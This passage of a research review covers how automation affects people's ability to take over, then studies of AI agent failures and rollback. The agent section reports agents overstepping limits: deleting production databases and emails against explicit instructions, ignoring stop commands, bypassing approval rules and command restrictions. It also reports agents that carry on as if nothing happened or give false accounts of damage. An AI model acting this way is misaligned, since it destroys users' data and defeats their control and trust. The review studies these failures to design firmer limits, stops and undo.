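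With ties, the divisor becomes √(a × b), where a is the number of pairs that differ in automation and b is the number that differ in score. Suppose an experiment has three degrees of automation, and scores tie at the two lower degrees but are significantly worse at the highest. No pairs are concordant and two are discordant. All three pairs differ in automation and two differ in score, so tau is (0 − 2)/√(3 × 2) = −0.82.

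The meta-analysis gave these averages:

| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average tau | p (one-tailed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | .509 | Below .001 |
| Return-to-manual performance | 9 | −.337 | .03 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.294 | About .05 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −.242 | About .05 |

Return-to-manual performance is how well people do a task by hand after the automation that did it fails. Ignoring ties, a tau of .509 means that about 75% of pairs are in the same order on both variables, and a tau of −.337 means that about 67% are in opposite orders.

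The evidence that more automation helps in routine work is much stronger than the evidence that it does harm when the automation fails. Twelve of the 16 experiments found the routine benefit. Return-to-manual performance fell with more automation in five of nine experiments, barely changed in three and improved in one. The researchers also used one-tailed tests, which detect an effect only in the predicted direction. Two-tailed tests would roughly double the p-values, to about .06 for return-to-manual performance and .10 for situation awareness, both above the usual .05 threshold.

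Situation awareness is hard to measure. Some experimenters pause the simulation, blank the screens and ask people what is happening. Others infer a loss of awareness from mistakes, such as following wrong advice. The meta-analysis combined results from both methods. Awareness fell with more automation in five experiments, did not change in four and rose in two. A rise is plausible when people have nothing else to do, because automation frees them to look around. If they have a second task, they tend to give the freed attention to that instead.

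The meta-analysis also suggested that the most important step in automation is from only gathering or analysing information to also choosing what to do. Six experiments compared automation on either side of this step. The average tau was .68 for routine performance and −.90 for return-to-manual performance, but only two of the experiments measured the latter, and both came from the same group in Berlin. People remember things better when they have produced them themselves, so a person who chooses each action may keep a better grasp of the situation than one who approves the automation's choice.

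### A life-support system run by students

One of those two experiments, reported in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), had 56 engineering students look after a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. The system ran itself until something broke, such as a valve. The student then had to find the cause, order the right repair, and control the affected part by hand for the minute the repair took. Everyone first completed a training session of four and a half hours and passed a test.

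The students worked in four groups of 14. One group had no help. A second had an aid that diagnosed each fault, and a third had an aid that also listed the actions to take. The fourth group's aid did both and, once the student approved, carried out the actions too. The experiment had five 40-minute blocks with six matched faults in each. Every group worked by hand in the first and last blocks, and the three aided groups used their aids in the middle three.

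While the aids worked, students who had one ordered the right repair first time in nearly 100% of cases, compared with 91% for the group without an aid. Students with the most automated aid took an average of 20.9 seconds to order the repair, while the other two aided groups took about 28. All three aids gave the same diagnosis, so the faster group was probably checking it less. Oxygen was also outside the target range for less time in that group, at 103 seconds compared with 143 and 138 in the other two.

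In the last block, the students had to do everything by hand again. All three groups that had used aids found faults faster than in the first block, and none had become significantly less accurate. Students whose aids had left the actions to them controlled the oxygen better than in the first block, while those whose aid had carried out the actions did slightly worse. Manzey and colleagues call the evidence for this effect weak. It reached significance when they combined the two less automated groups, from which they had lost four students' data because of technical problems.

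The boundary in this result differs from the one in the meta-analysis. Students who received a list of actions recovered as well as students who received only a diagnosis, and recovery was worse when the aid also carried out the actions. Two tied groups and one worse group give the tau of −0.82 worked out above. Because tau is based on ranks, it does not measure how far apart the groups were, so this value does not necessarily mean a very strong effect.

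At the end of the fourth block, the experiment had each aid give a wrong diagnosis for the first time, and 18 of the 42 students with aids followed it. The degree of automation made no significant difference to how many did so. In the group without an aid, 13 of 14 identified the same fault correctly. Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading needed to show that it was wrong. They spent no longer on each reading than usual, whereas students who caught the error slowed down.

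Manzey and colleagues think many of these students looked at the readings without taking them in. Their second experiment, with 88 students, therefore included questions about what the students had just seen. Its results suggest that people follow bad advice because they skip checks, look without paying attention, or notice the contradiction and trust the aid anyway. Researchers cannot tell the last two from a proper check using only a record of which screens somebody opened.

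### Does the pattern hold for professionals?

In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), Jamieson and Skraaning pointed out that only four of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis used anyone other than students. One of the four tested military personnel on a task outside their expertise. None of the four found that more automation reduced awareness or return-to-manual performance.

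The four studies are weaker evidence against the hypothesis than they seem. Only one, with air traffic controllers, measured return-to-manual performance. Another had six participants, and a third had three in each condition, so both could have missed any effect that wasn't very large. The meta-analysis included too few experiments with experts to tell whether expertise affects the trade-off, although it reported that expertise made no difference.

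Students can sometimes stand in for professional operators in studies. *Novices as models of expert operators*, based on work at a US nuclear regulator's test facility, concludes that students can help identify safety problems related to workload. This does not show whether they recover from failures as professionals do, since students who have just learned a task lack long experience with it.

In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the hypothesis with licensed nuclear operators in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole control room. Eight crews of three used a computerised procedure system at four degrees of automation. While they were testing the plant's pressure relief system, one valve stuck open. The automation could not proceed to its next step, and the crew needed to close another valve to stop the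 leak. Later disturbances set off the relief system again, so a crew that had not dealt with the stuck valve faced it a second and third time.

More automation had no detectable effect on workload or on how well the crews handled the failure. Situation awareness rose, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts.

Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test, and others joined the argument later. The objections differ in strength:

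- **The automation did not fail.** A valve failed, and the procedure system worked as designed. An aid that helps people manage faults might well improve their response to a fault elsewhere. Another defender of the hypothesis rejected this objection, because real automation often gets into trouble through the equipment it depends on. MCAS, on the 737 MAX, is an example. But the experiment still says little about crews who suddenly have to work without their aid.
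- **The awareness measure was unsuitable.** After each scenario, operators rated how important eight plant readings had been. An operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. Operators also answered at the end, when they might have worked out what they had missed earlier. This is a strong objection, and it leaves little reason to believe that awareness really rose.
- **The operators themselves noticed a cost.** They reported feeling less involved with more automation. The experimenters answered that the operators might have disliked an unfamiliar system, which is possible, but these were the people best placed to notice.
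- **Eight crews are too few.** The experimenters added data from two more scenarios and again found no effect on response time (p = .78) or task performance (p = .70). They calculated that the larger analysis had a 94% chance of detecting an effect of the size they assumed. This answers much of the objection, though a smaller effect could still matter in a nuclear plant.
- **There was no measure of routine performance.** The experiment could therefore test only half of the trade-off.

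Critics also argued that a crew would expect trouble with a valve after the first scenario. The experimenters replied that they had randomised the order of the conditions, and that many crews did not learn the solution. Some found it early and others never did.

Defenders of the hypothesis also cite a list of 26 aircraft accidents and incidents related to automation, 58% of which involved pilots who had lost awareness or were no longer closely involved in flying. These were professionals in real cockpits, so the problem is not limited to students. But the list leaves out flights on which pilots handled a failure well or automation prevented an accident, so it cannot show that a higher degree of automation makes a bad recovery more likely.

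The hypothesis still describes what often happens when people have learned a task in hours and then have to do it without help. The size of the effect is unknown, and Wickens and colleagues themselves say that whether the hypothesis applies to complex real work is an open issue. Most people who use AI products are more like the students than the nuclear crews, so the laboratory findings are a better guide to how they would recover than to how a licensed crew would.

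Designers cannot simply pick a moderate amount of automation, because the degree of automation is only a ranking. It cannot show whether an aid that fully automates diagnosis is more or less automated than one that partly automates both diagnosis and action. Jamieson and Skraaning cite a US aviation report on airlines that had based their policies on fixed levels of automation. Several of these airlines dropped the levels because pilots combine autopilot functions in ways that do not fit on a single scale.

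More automation can be worthwhile even if it makes recovery worse. In a hypothetical example, more automation saves 10 seconds on each routine task but adds five minutes to the recovery from each failure. It saves time overall if it fails less than once in 31 tasks. If it adds an hour to each recovery instead, it has to fail less than once in 361 tasks. When a failure can injure somebody, the time saved on routine work is a poor measure of the automation's value.

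Another weakness of driving experiments is that they cover few kinds of failure. One review of 164 studies used Skraaning and Jamieson's taxonomy to classify 93 failure events. In 82 of these events, the automation entered an unexpected or hidden mode of operation. Only two studies used a systemic failure, such as a false sensor reading fed to software that is working correctly. Many of the studies used similar takeover scenarios, so their results may not show much about how drivers respond when the car fails to detect a problem and therefore issues no takeover request.

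### Pilots who rarely fly by hand

Losing a skill takes much longer than losing track of a situation, which happens in minutes. Researchers can seldom run an experiment for years, so they usually study skill loss by comparing people who have had different amounts of practice.

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The researchers varied the amount of automation, introduced failures, graded the flying, and asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Flight Safety Foundation's *Use It or Lose It* reports that the pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display.

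Casner told Inside Science that hand-eye skills are like riding a bike, and that "once you learn them well they tend to stick around". Cognitive skills, by contrast, require a person to stop and reason from experience. In the experiment, pilots whose minds wandered more often while the automation flew tended to do worse on the cognitive tasks.

The study had no earlier test of the same pilots and no comparison group that had flown without automation, so it cannot show that their skills had declined. The pilots may never have learned some of these skills well, just as the crew of Air France 447 had never trained for manual flight at high altitude. NASA researchers have also criticised airlines for training pilots on only one example of each abnormal event, which can teach them to recognise that example without preparing them for variations.

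*Flying the Needles* (2016) reports less reassuring results on hand-eye skills. In it, 126 randomly selected airline captains and first officers from short-haul and long-haul fleets flew an approach by hand, using basic instrument readings to stay on the path to the runway. Long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings, strayed further from the path than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted precision better than total flying experience did.

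Both results can be right. A pilot may keep enough skill to satisfy an examiner and still lose some precision that can show up in measurements of the aircraft's path. The larger study gives better evidence that practice matters. But long-haul pilots also fly different aircraft and work different hours, so practice may not explain the whole gap.

### Doctors after the arrival of AI

The best-known recent case comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021 to point out possible growths. From then on, each examination was randomly assigned, by date, to be done with or without the AI. The researchers compared examinations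 without AI in the three months before its introduction with those without AI in the three months after.

The 19 doctors who carried out the examinations had each already done more than 2,000. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795) before they began using the AI and in 22.4% (145 of 648) afterwards, according to The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists*. The true fall is probably between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points, based on the 95% confidence interval in HMP Global Learning Network's *AI Exposure May Reduce Polyp Detection Skills*.

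The patients in the two periods might have differed. The odds of finding an adenoma were 3.6 times as high in patients aged 60 or over, but a rough calculation suggests that age alone is unlikely to explain the fall. If half of the patients in the first period were 60 or over, doctors would have found adenomas in about 16% of the younger patients and 41% of the older ones. For the overall rate to fall by six points, the share of older patients would have had to drop from 50% to about 26%. The researchers also adjusted for age and sex, and the odds were still 31% lower after the AI was introduced.

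Workload is harder to rule out. The second period also included 734 examinations with AI, so the total rose from 795 to 1,382. If the same doctors did nearly twice as many in the same time, they may have been tired or hurried. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than before AI was introduced. Something may have affected all the examinations, such as workload or the reasons patients came in, or the doctors may have become less thorough whether or not the AI was on.

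Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over 2,000 procedures. Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that the drop in detection pointed to "a genuine change in behavior". Doctors who expect a prompt may search less actively, even on days when no prompt will come. They might correct that habit of attention faster than they could regain a lost skill. The study could not test this because it did not follow the doctors through a long period without AI. It also did not include centres that never adopted the AI, so it could not show whether detection fell there too.

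### Programmers and students who never learn the skill

Someone who uses AI from the start may never acquire the skills that experienced doctors and pilots could lose. Failure to acquire a skill is easier to study than its loss because researchers can assign learners to work with or without AI help.

In January 2026, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin reported an experiment at Anthropic with 52 mostly junior programmers. All of them knew Python but not the software library the task required. Half could ask an AI assistant for help. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI. Those who had used the assistant averaged 50%, compared with 67% for those who had written the code themselves. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a programmer needs most when AI-written code fails. The AI group finished the task about two minutes sooner, but that difference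 was not statistically significant.

Random assignment makes it unlikely that the groups differed much in ability. But the experiment covered one short task, and the quiz followed immediately. A programmer who uses the same library every week might catch up, or might keep asking the AI and fall further behind.

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran a larger experiment with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. Some pupils practised mathematics with a chatbot that worked like ordinary ChatGPT, others with a version designed as a tutor, and the rest with only their books and notes. The tutor gave hints and had the teachers' solutions and common mistakes built in. During practice, pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than those without AI, and pupils with the tutor scored 127% higher. The pupils then took an exam without AI. Those who had used the ordinary chatbot scored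 17% lower than those who had practised without AI, and those who had used the tutor scored about the same as that group.

Many pupils had asked the ordinary chatbot for the answer, so they had less practice at finding it. The chatbot also made mistakes, which may have taught them something false, so the results do not isolate the effect of skipping the work. Still, they show that performance with help can be a very poor guide to performance without it. The pupils with the ordinary chatbot did not realise that they had learned less, and people who overestimate their skill have little reason to practise before the AI fails.

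### What helps people stay able to take over

Regular practice is the obvious remedy for fading skill, but few trials have tested it. The results for long-haul pilots in *Flying the Needles* suggest that recent practice matters more than years of experience. In a 1996 experiment by Raja Parasuraman and colleagues, participants supervised automated engine monitoring in a flight simulation while doing other tasks. Midway through, some of them did the monitoring manually for ten minutes and then returned it to the automation. Afterwards, they detected significantly more of the automation's failures than participants who had only supervised.

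That shows an effect on attention within a few hours, but not how much practice would preserve a skill for a year. Casner's results suggest practising the skills that fade. Pilots who fly by hand while a map display navigates for them practise their hand flying, which lasts anyway, but not their navigation. By the same reasoning, a programmer who wants to be able to work without AI needs to find some bugs unaided, because typing out code that the AI has already designed gives little practice in the necessary thinking.

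Designers can also leave part of the decision to the user. In the Berlin experiment, students who carried out the actions themselves became better at controlling the oxygen, even though the aid had told them what to do. In Turkey, students given hints avoided the lower exam scores that came with ready answers. Programmers who asked the AI for explanations as well as code tended to do better in the quiz. But they chose to work that way, so they may simply have been keener to learn.

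Keeping people involved slows routine work, since the most automated aid tested in Berlin was also the fastest. But more automation does not always make people less attentive. Manzey and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with much the same task, in which an aid acted by itself unless the participant vetoed it. People with that aid did better after it failed than people whose aid only advised them, apparently because they had spent longer checking its diagnoses. However, the veto gave them a fixed period in which to check, and practice also affected the results, so the higher degree of automation may not explain the difference.

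Adaptive automation changes how much the machine does while the work is going on. It can take over tasks when a person is overloaded and hand them back when things are quiet. Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, pooled 35 studies that compared it with manual work or with automation that stayed the same. The results are in Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two groups in standard deviations:

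| Outcome | Average effect (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Better task performance | 0.35 | 0.10 to 0.60 |
| Better safety and handling of failures | 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.55 |
| Lower workload | 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.75 |

If scores follow a normal distribution, a g of 0.30 means that the average person with adaptive automation does better than about 62% of people without it, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The safety outcome includes both situation awareness and recovery from failures, so the number does not measure recovery alone. Johnson gives all the figures as approximate, and the three intervals have exactly the same width, which would be surprising if they were precise. Because the comparison mixes manual work with fixed automation, a designer choosing between adaptive and fixed automation cannot tell from these averages how much the adapting itself contributes.

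The effect of changing the amount of automation seems to depend on what triggers the change. Systems that responded to the person's state, such as signs of overload, had the largest effects, followed by those that responded to events. Systems that stepped in when performance dropped had the smallest and least consistent effects. In some experiments they increased workload, fatigue and anxiety, perhaps because people felt the machine was correcting them. An unexpected change can also leave a person unsure who is in control, so the system needs to show what it is doing and let the user overrule it quickly.

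None of the 35 studies measured whether people kept their skills over the long term. Two tested manual performance after a period with adaptive automation. One found no difference from fixed automation, and the other found a slight decline because the automation had handled the critical parts of the task. An adaptive system that takes over whenever work becomes difficult leaves people to practise only the easy parts, so they would also need to practise hard cases in conditions where a mistake can do no harm.

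## Stopping and undoing what an AI agent has done

Someone who takes over from an AI agent has to deal with what it has already done, because stopping the agent doesn't restore the files it deleted or recall the messages it sent. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined 695 incidents to find out what people could see, stop and undo when an agent failed.

### What 695 incidents can show

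The researchers started with 3,754 records in two public catalogues, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository, as they stood on 17 June 2026. They then narrowed these down:

1. They searched for 98 agent products by name, for records tagged "agentic", and for titles containing "agent" or "bot". This gave 979 records.
2. They removed 29 duplicates.
3. They read the linked news reports and dropped 255 more. In 135 of these the system was not an agent, in 52 it had caused no actual harm, and in 68 the harm did not arise between the agent and the people using or encountering it.

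Their definition of an agent is broad, and covers chatbots and voice assistants as well as systems that write and run code. They coded autonomy as low if the user took part in each step and high if the agent worked alone between the user's instructions. To find the types of failure, two researchers described what had gone wrong in 200 incidents, grouped the descriptions, and revised the groups over more than sixteen rounds. They ended with 12 types, and an incident could belong to several:

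| Failure | Incidents | At high autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| The agent goes beyond what the user asked | 261 | 91 |
| The source of information is unclear | 224 | 40 |
| An error goes undetected | 152 | 38 |
| The agent's role, or that it is an AI, is unclear | 88 | 25 |
| The user cannot easily pause, redirect or limit the agent | 81 | 36 |
| There is no time to intervene | 60 | 54 |
| The agent's behaviour drifts over repeated use | 56 | 13 |
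| The user becomes dependent on the agent | 54 | 5 |
| Authority given for one purpose spreads to others | 44 | 28 |
| An attempted stop or handover fails | 42 | 17 |
| Nobody can effectively repair the harm | 42 | 20 |
| The user cannot see what the agent is doing | 38 | 19 |

Lack of time to intervene appears in 22% of the 242 high-autonomy incidents and about 1% of the 453 low-autonomy ones. This makes sense, since an agent that works alone can finish a harmful action before anyone looks.

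The counts do not show how common these failures are, because nobody knows how many tasks agents completed without trouble. Journalists also prefer severe cases and well-known consumer products, while companies rarely publicise failures that their own staff catch. The high-autonomy cases come mostly from recent years, so differences between the two groups may partly reflect newer products. The search also missed some cases. The researchers checked 280 of the records it had not picked up and found 23 that belonged in the collection, which suggests that it missed about 230 in total.

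The count of 42 failed repairs is especially uncertain because neither catalogue records whether anyone could undo the outcome. A case counts only if a news report happened to mention that repair failed. More than half of the 42 cases also involve low autonomy, and what needed repair in those was usually a statement. In one, Microsoft's Copilot falsely described a German journalist as the perpetrator of crimes the journalist had reported on, and the claims reappeared three days after they were removed.

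The individual cases are more useful than the totals. They show that a user needs a limit the agent cannot cross, a way to stop the agent while it is running, and a way to undo what it has done.

### A limit that holds

In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a company's live production database, which its customers' data depended on, after the founder had explicitly told the agent not to change anything. Wang and colleagues argue that a prohibition in a prompt is only a request, which the agent weighs against its other instructions.

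Instructions to an agent can fail in two ways. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files and found 56 in which the agent had not followed an explicit instruction. In 38 of these, the agent ignored the instruction. In 28, the software had dropped it while condensing the text the model was working from, which happens when a session gets long. Some reports involved both. A better model might ignore fewer instructions, but it still could not follow those missing from its text.

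Software that blocks an action whatever the model decides is a firmer limit. Many coding agents check each command against a list of forbidden ones, but several commands can have the same effect. In 77 of the reports, an agent got around a restriction on its built-in tools by running an ordinary system command. A limit on the effect is harder to avoid. For example, an agent whose database password only permits reading cannot delete the data, however it words the command.

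Even a real limit can fail when an AI agent inherits a person's access. In December 2025, Amazon assigned its Kiro agent to fix a bug, and the agent inherited the elevated access of the engineer it was working for. Production changes normally needed approval from two people, but this access let the agent bypass the rule. It decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working in, and an AWS service in mainland China went down for about 13 hours. An agent therefore needs its own account, with only the permissions its task requires, because a person's account carries any exceptions the organisation made because it trusted that person's judgement.

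Users may turn off limits that are too tight. One user of Cursor, a coding tool, turned off its protection against deletion so that the agent could clear up some duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project. Permission to delete files only in the folder with the duplicates would have let the agent do the job and protected the rest of the project.

### A stop that works

A director of alignment at Meta, who works on making AI systems do what people intend, gave an agent built on the open-source OpenClaw software access to her Gmail inbox. Yan (2026) notes in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* that the director had told the agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages in bulk anyway. She used her phone to send repeated commands to stop, but it carried on. She had to shut down the program from her computer, and by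 then it had irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails.

She noticed the failure at once, understood it and knew what to do, so training or a clearer display would have helped little. Her phone had no control that acted on the running program. Her messages went to the agent as further instructions, so stopping depended on the agent following them. A reliable stop button has to cut off the agent's access to its tools without waiting for the model to respond, and be available on every device from which the user can start a task.

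A stop also has to cover work the agent has already queued or passed on. In an older incident, an Australian telecoms company's bot kept sending technicians to jobs by mistake while staff tried to stop it. Switching off the bot would not have recalled technicians already on the road, so somebody also had to cancel their jobs. Stopping an agent partway through a task can also create new problems. If a user stops an agent after it has moved 600 of 1,000 files to a new folder, neither folder is complete, and the user needs a list of the files that moved.

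Slowing the agent down can give the user time to act. Suppose a mailbox agent is wrongly deleting messages and its user needs three minutes to reach a computer. The user would lose 30 messages if the agent deletes ten a minute, and 300 if it deletes 100 a minute. The slower limit would hardly inconvenience someone who wants a few messages deleted, but it would make clearing out an old mailbox tedious. For that job, it would be better to move the messages to a folder that keeps them for 30 days.

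### A way back

Sometimes an agent does damage too quickly for any stop to prevent it. Cursor's coding agent, mentioned earlier, deleted a database belonging to a company called PocketOS in about nine seconds. The agent was doing a routine task in a test environment and used an access token, a kind of password for programs, that somebody had issued for managing internet domain names. The token also allowed the agent to delete production data, and it deleted the live database along with every backup stored at the same level. Those backups could have survived a broken disk, but the same token could delete both them and the original. This is a common-cause failure, and the remedy is to keep a backup that the agent's credentials give it no access to.

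In another case, a user asked Google's Antigravity agent to clear the cache, or temporary files, of a single project. The agent deleted an entire drive partition with a command that bypasses the recycle bin, so the user could not restore the files from there. Attempts to recover them largely failed.

Zhong and colleagues classified reports by how recoverable the damage was, where this was clear. Recovery was easy in 31% of these reports and took considerable effort in 29%, while in 40% some or all of the loss was permanent. People are more likely to report a loss they can't fix, so the true share of permanent losses is probably lower. The figures also include some attacks that security researchers demonstrated.

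Users cannot rely on the agent to tell them about the damage. In 68% of the reports that described the agent's reaction, it continued as if nothing had gone wrong. In another 11%, it gave a false account, which in one case included made-up recovery steps. A user who discovers a loss should stop the agent and look for a saved copy before asking it to fix anything, because further work on the same disk can overwrite files that recovery software might still find.

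### What exact restoration requires

Rollback means restoring an earlier saved state after an unwanted change. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, give three conditions for doing this exactly:

1. Somebody or something recorded the earlier state in full before the change.
2. The user, or the agent acting for the user, already has permission to write that state back and doesn't need anyone else to do it.
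3. No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

A log can meet the first condition but fail the second. For example, it may record that an employee had access to a folder yesterday, but only an administrator can restore that access. Anything an outsider has read fails the third condition, since deleting a public post, for example, doesn't make its readers forget it.

When exact restoration is impossible, compensation may be enough. This means offsetting an action that cannot be exactly reversed, for example with a refund. Some effects allow neither. Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes and suggest how much freedom an agent should have with each:

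| Class | What recovery involves | Example | Suggested rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing to undo | Reading a calendar | Act |
| R1, restorable | Writing back a saved state | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Act, then tell the user |
| R2, compensable | A known further step, at a limited cost the user accepts | Making a booking with a fixed cancellation fee | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
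| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Removing someone's access to a system | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing restores or offsets it | Emailing a confidential document to a customer | Never act without explicit permission |

These examples are only illustrations, because the class of a real action depends on the circumstances. Editing a file is R1 only if saving the copy succeeded; otherwise, the system has to treat the edit as R4. Even closing a browser tab can't always be fully undone. When researchers reopened a closed tab that had contained unsent text in a plain text box, Chrome and Firefox restored the text, but Safari did not. None of the three restored text from an editor with formatting.

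One action can also have several effects, and it is classed by the one that is hardest to undo. A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31. A refund would compensate for that purchase. Another agent, while exploring a gym's booking system, removed a different member from a waiting list and then reported that it could not restore the member's place. That member had never used the agent, so an apology to the user would not help them.

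The classes do not measure severity. A wrong bank transfer may be compensable in principle, but it can still leave somebody unable to pay the rent while the bank sorts it out. The labels are also not firmly established. Waghmare and Sufi drafted them, with AI help, for 536 tools that agents can use. They put 333 in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4. Of the 203 tools that change something, only 15% were restorable and 57% were irreversible. Sufi reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed. Of the 148 ratings, 75 matched the draft, 67 put the tool in a higher class and six put it in a lower one. With so much disagreement, the scheme is more useful for deciding what to ask about an action than for looking up its class.

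### Compensation across several steps

Many tasks combine actions from different classes. Suppose an agent books a hotel, then a flight, and then finds that the concert the user wanted to attend has sold out. Database engineers handle such a sequence as a saga, in which each step has a matching step that offsets it. If a later step fails, the software runs the offsetting steps in reverse order. Here it would cancel the flight for a fee of, say, £40, and then cancel the hotel without charge. The user loses £40 and has no trip, which is acceptable only if they had agreed to that risk.

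This works if every offsetting step exists and succeeds. A non-refundable flight can't be offset, and an airline's website may be down when the agent tries to cancel. The order of the steps therefore matters. An agent that tried to buy the concert ticket first would have found the problem before spending anything, and one that left the non-refundable flight until last would have risked the least money.

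### When an undo erases a colleague's work

Writing back a saved copy can do harm even when all the data is there. Waghmare and Sufi tested what happens when somebody edits a file after the agent's mistake and before the undo. An invented notice shows the problem. The agent wrongly changes the opening hours, and then a colleague updates the contact:

| | Before the agent's edit | After the agent's edit | After the colleague's edit |
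|---|---|---|---|
| Opening hours | 9 to 5 | 9 to 3 | 9 to 3 |
| Contact | Ana | Ana | Ben |

Restoring the first version brings back the right hours, but it also brings back Ana and erases the colleague's update. A program could prevent this by comparing the current file with the version the agent left and cancelling the restore if they differ. That protects the colleague's work but leaves the wrong hours in place.

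A three-way merge uses all three versions and goes through the file line by line:

1. The opening hours have not changed since the agent's edit, so the program puts back the original, 9 to 5.
2. The agent never changed the contact, so the program keeps the colleague's version, Ben.
3. If the agent and the colleague had both changed the same line, the program would leave the file alone and ask a person to decide.

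In the tests, restoring the whole file erased the later work every time. The merge removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's whenever the two were in separate paragraphs, and left the decision to a person when they were on the same line. Each situation had four test files, which differed only in their characters and line endings, so the tests show how the methods behave but do not measure how often they succeed in practice. Waghmare and Sufi tested only edits made one after another, and did not test what happens if a colleague saves the file while the undo is running.

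A merge compares text without access to the reasons behind it. If the colleague had named Ben because Ben covers the shorter day, the merged notice would send callers to the wrong person, and the program would report no conflict.

The same problem occurs in databases and version control. In one database test, an agent created a table, somebody added a row to it, and the undo deleted the table along with the row. The database then looked as it had before the agent acted, so a check against the starting state would have passed. Git, the system that most programmers use to keep versions of their code, has a common undo command that removes the latest saved set of changes. When a colleague had saved changes after the agent did, this command removed the colleague's changes from the history and left the agent's. The colleague's file was still on disk, but only somebody who noticed the removal would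 have known to save it again. An undo therefore succeeds only if the mistake is gone and everything people did afterwards is still there.

### How well checkpoints work

A checkpoint is a saved state that a system can return to. An agent's checkpoint has to include its context as well as the files. The context is the record of instructions, actions and results that the model works from. If only the files are restored, the context still describes work that no longer exists.

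*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves a checkpoint each time the model makes a decision. When the agent judges that it is stuck, it picks an earlier checkpoint and writes a short note about what went wrong. The system restores both the files and the context from that checkpoint, adds the note, and lets the agent try again.

In one test of AgentRewind, the agent had to repair a software library and catalogue a set of images, six of which were deliberately damaged and had to stay that way. It ran the catalogue program with a wrong setting, which overwrote the damaged files with repaired ones. An agent without rollback made new damaged files, but they did not match the originals, and it met nine of the task's ten requirements. An agent that could only restart from the beginning recovered the originals each time but lost its repairs to the library, and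 it had met eight requirements after 26 restarts. AgentRewind returned to the moment before the mistake, kept the library repairs, and met all ten.

Across 82 engineering tasks, the same model completed 62.2% without AgentRewind and 87.8% with it. Removing either the file restoration or the note made results worse than having no rollback. Success fell to 43.9% without file restoration. It fell to 51.2% without the note, presumably because the agent repeated its mistakes.

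A harder test started from 50 runs that had already failed repeatedly. AgentRewind still failed on most of them, but it rescued 30%, compared with 8% for an agent told to try a different approach from where it was.

These results probably overstate how much the method helps. Zhuang and colleagues built the 82 tasks themselves, and many involve operations that destroy something the agent needs later. On a set of tasks from other researchers, success rose by much less, from 78.7% to 83.1%. On their own tasks, the agent also received a message after each attempt identifying the first requirement it had failed. An ordinary user's agent gets no such message, and it cannot rewind from a mistake that nobody has noticed.

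*Repeating Work Can Lower Energy per Successful Goal in LLM Agents* (2026) tested an agent whose tools failed late in a task. Going back to the start of the interrupted turn let the agent complete 27 to 29 of 30 goals for each type of failure. The agent had not made a mistake before the interruption, so it only had to repeat a correct step. *PrecogUI* (Kang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that operates phone apps by tapping the screen. The agent needed to recover in 12.4% to 18.6% of test runs, usually by going back a screen or closing a window, and it got back on track in about 70% of those runs. The researchers left out purchases and sent messages because the system could not undo them.

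AgentRewind has the same limit. It restores the files in the agent's working folder but does not undo anything the agent did over the network. Rollback can even lead the agent to repeat those actions. Suppose an agent pays an invoice at 10:00 and is then rolled back to a checkpoint from 9:55. Its context no longer contains the payment, so it may pay again. A unique order number protects against repeated requests after a lost reply, but it may not help here. As *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) explains, the restored agent may write a slightly different request, which the server treats as new. The software therefore needs a list of everything the agent has sent to the outside world, stored where a rollback does not erase it.

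Restoring a saved copy is also safer than asking an AI system to reverse its own change. Wang and Qi (2026), in *Recoverability and Verifier Strength*, studied software that rewrites an agent's standing instructions to improve it. When they restored the saved instructions, the agent's results returned to within the usual variation between runs. When a model had to reverse the change without the saved copy, the share of tasks that came out as before was 16 percentage points lower than that variation would explain. Restoring the copy did not correct results that had already gone out, and the new instructions had changed the outcome of 17% of tasks beyond normal variation while they were in use.

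*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works on agents that keep information between sessions, and describes rollback as the rarest capability among them. The survey found that researchers have focused more on how agents store and retrieve information than on how to control, recover or relinquish it. Tests so far show that rollback is useful for files, but they don't show how often it would help an ordinary user.

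### Reviewing changes before they count

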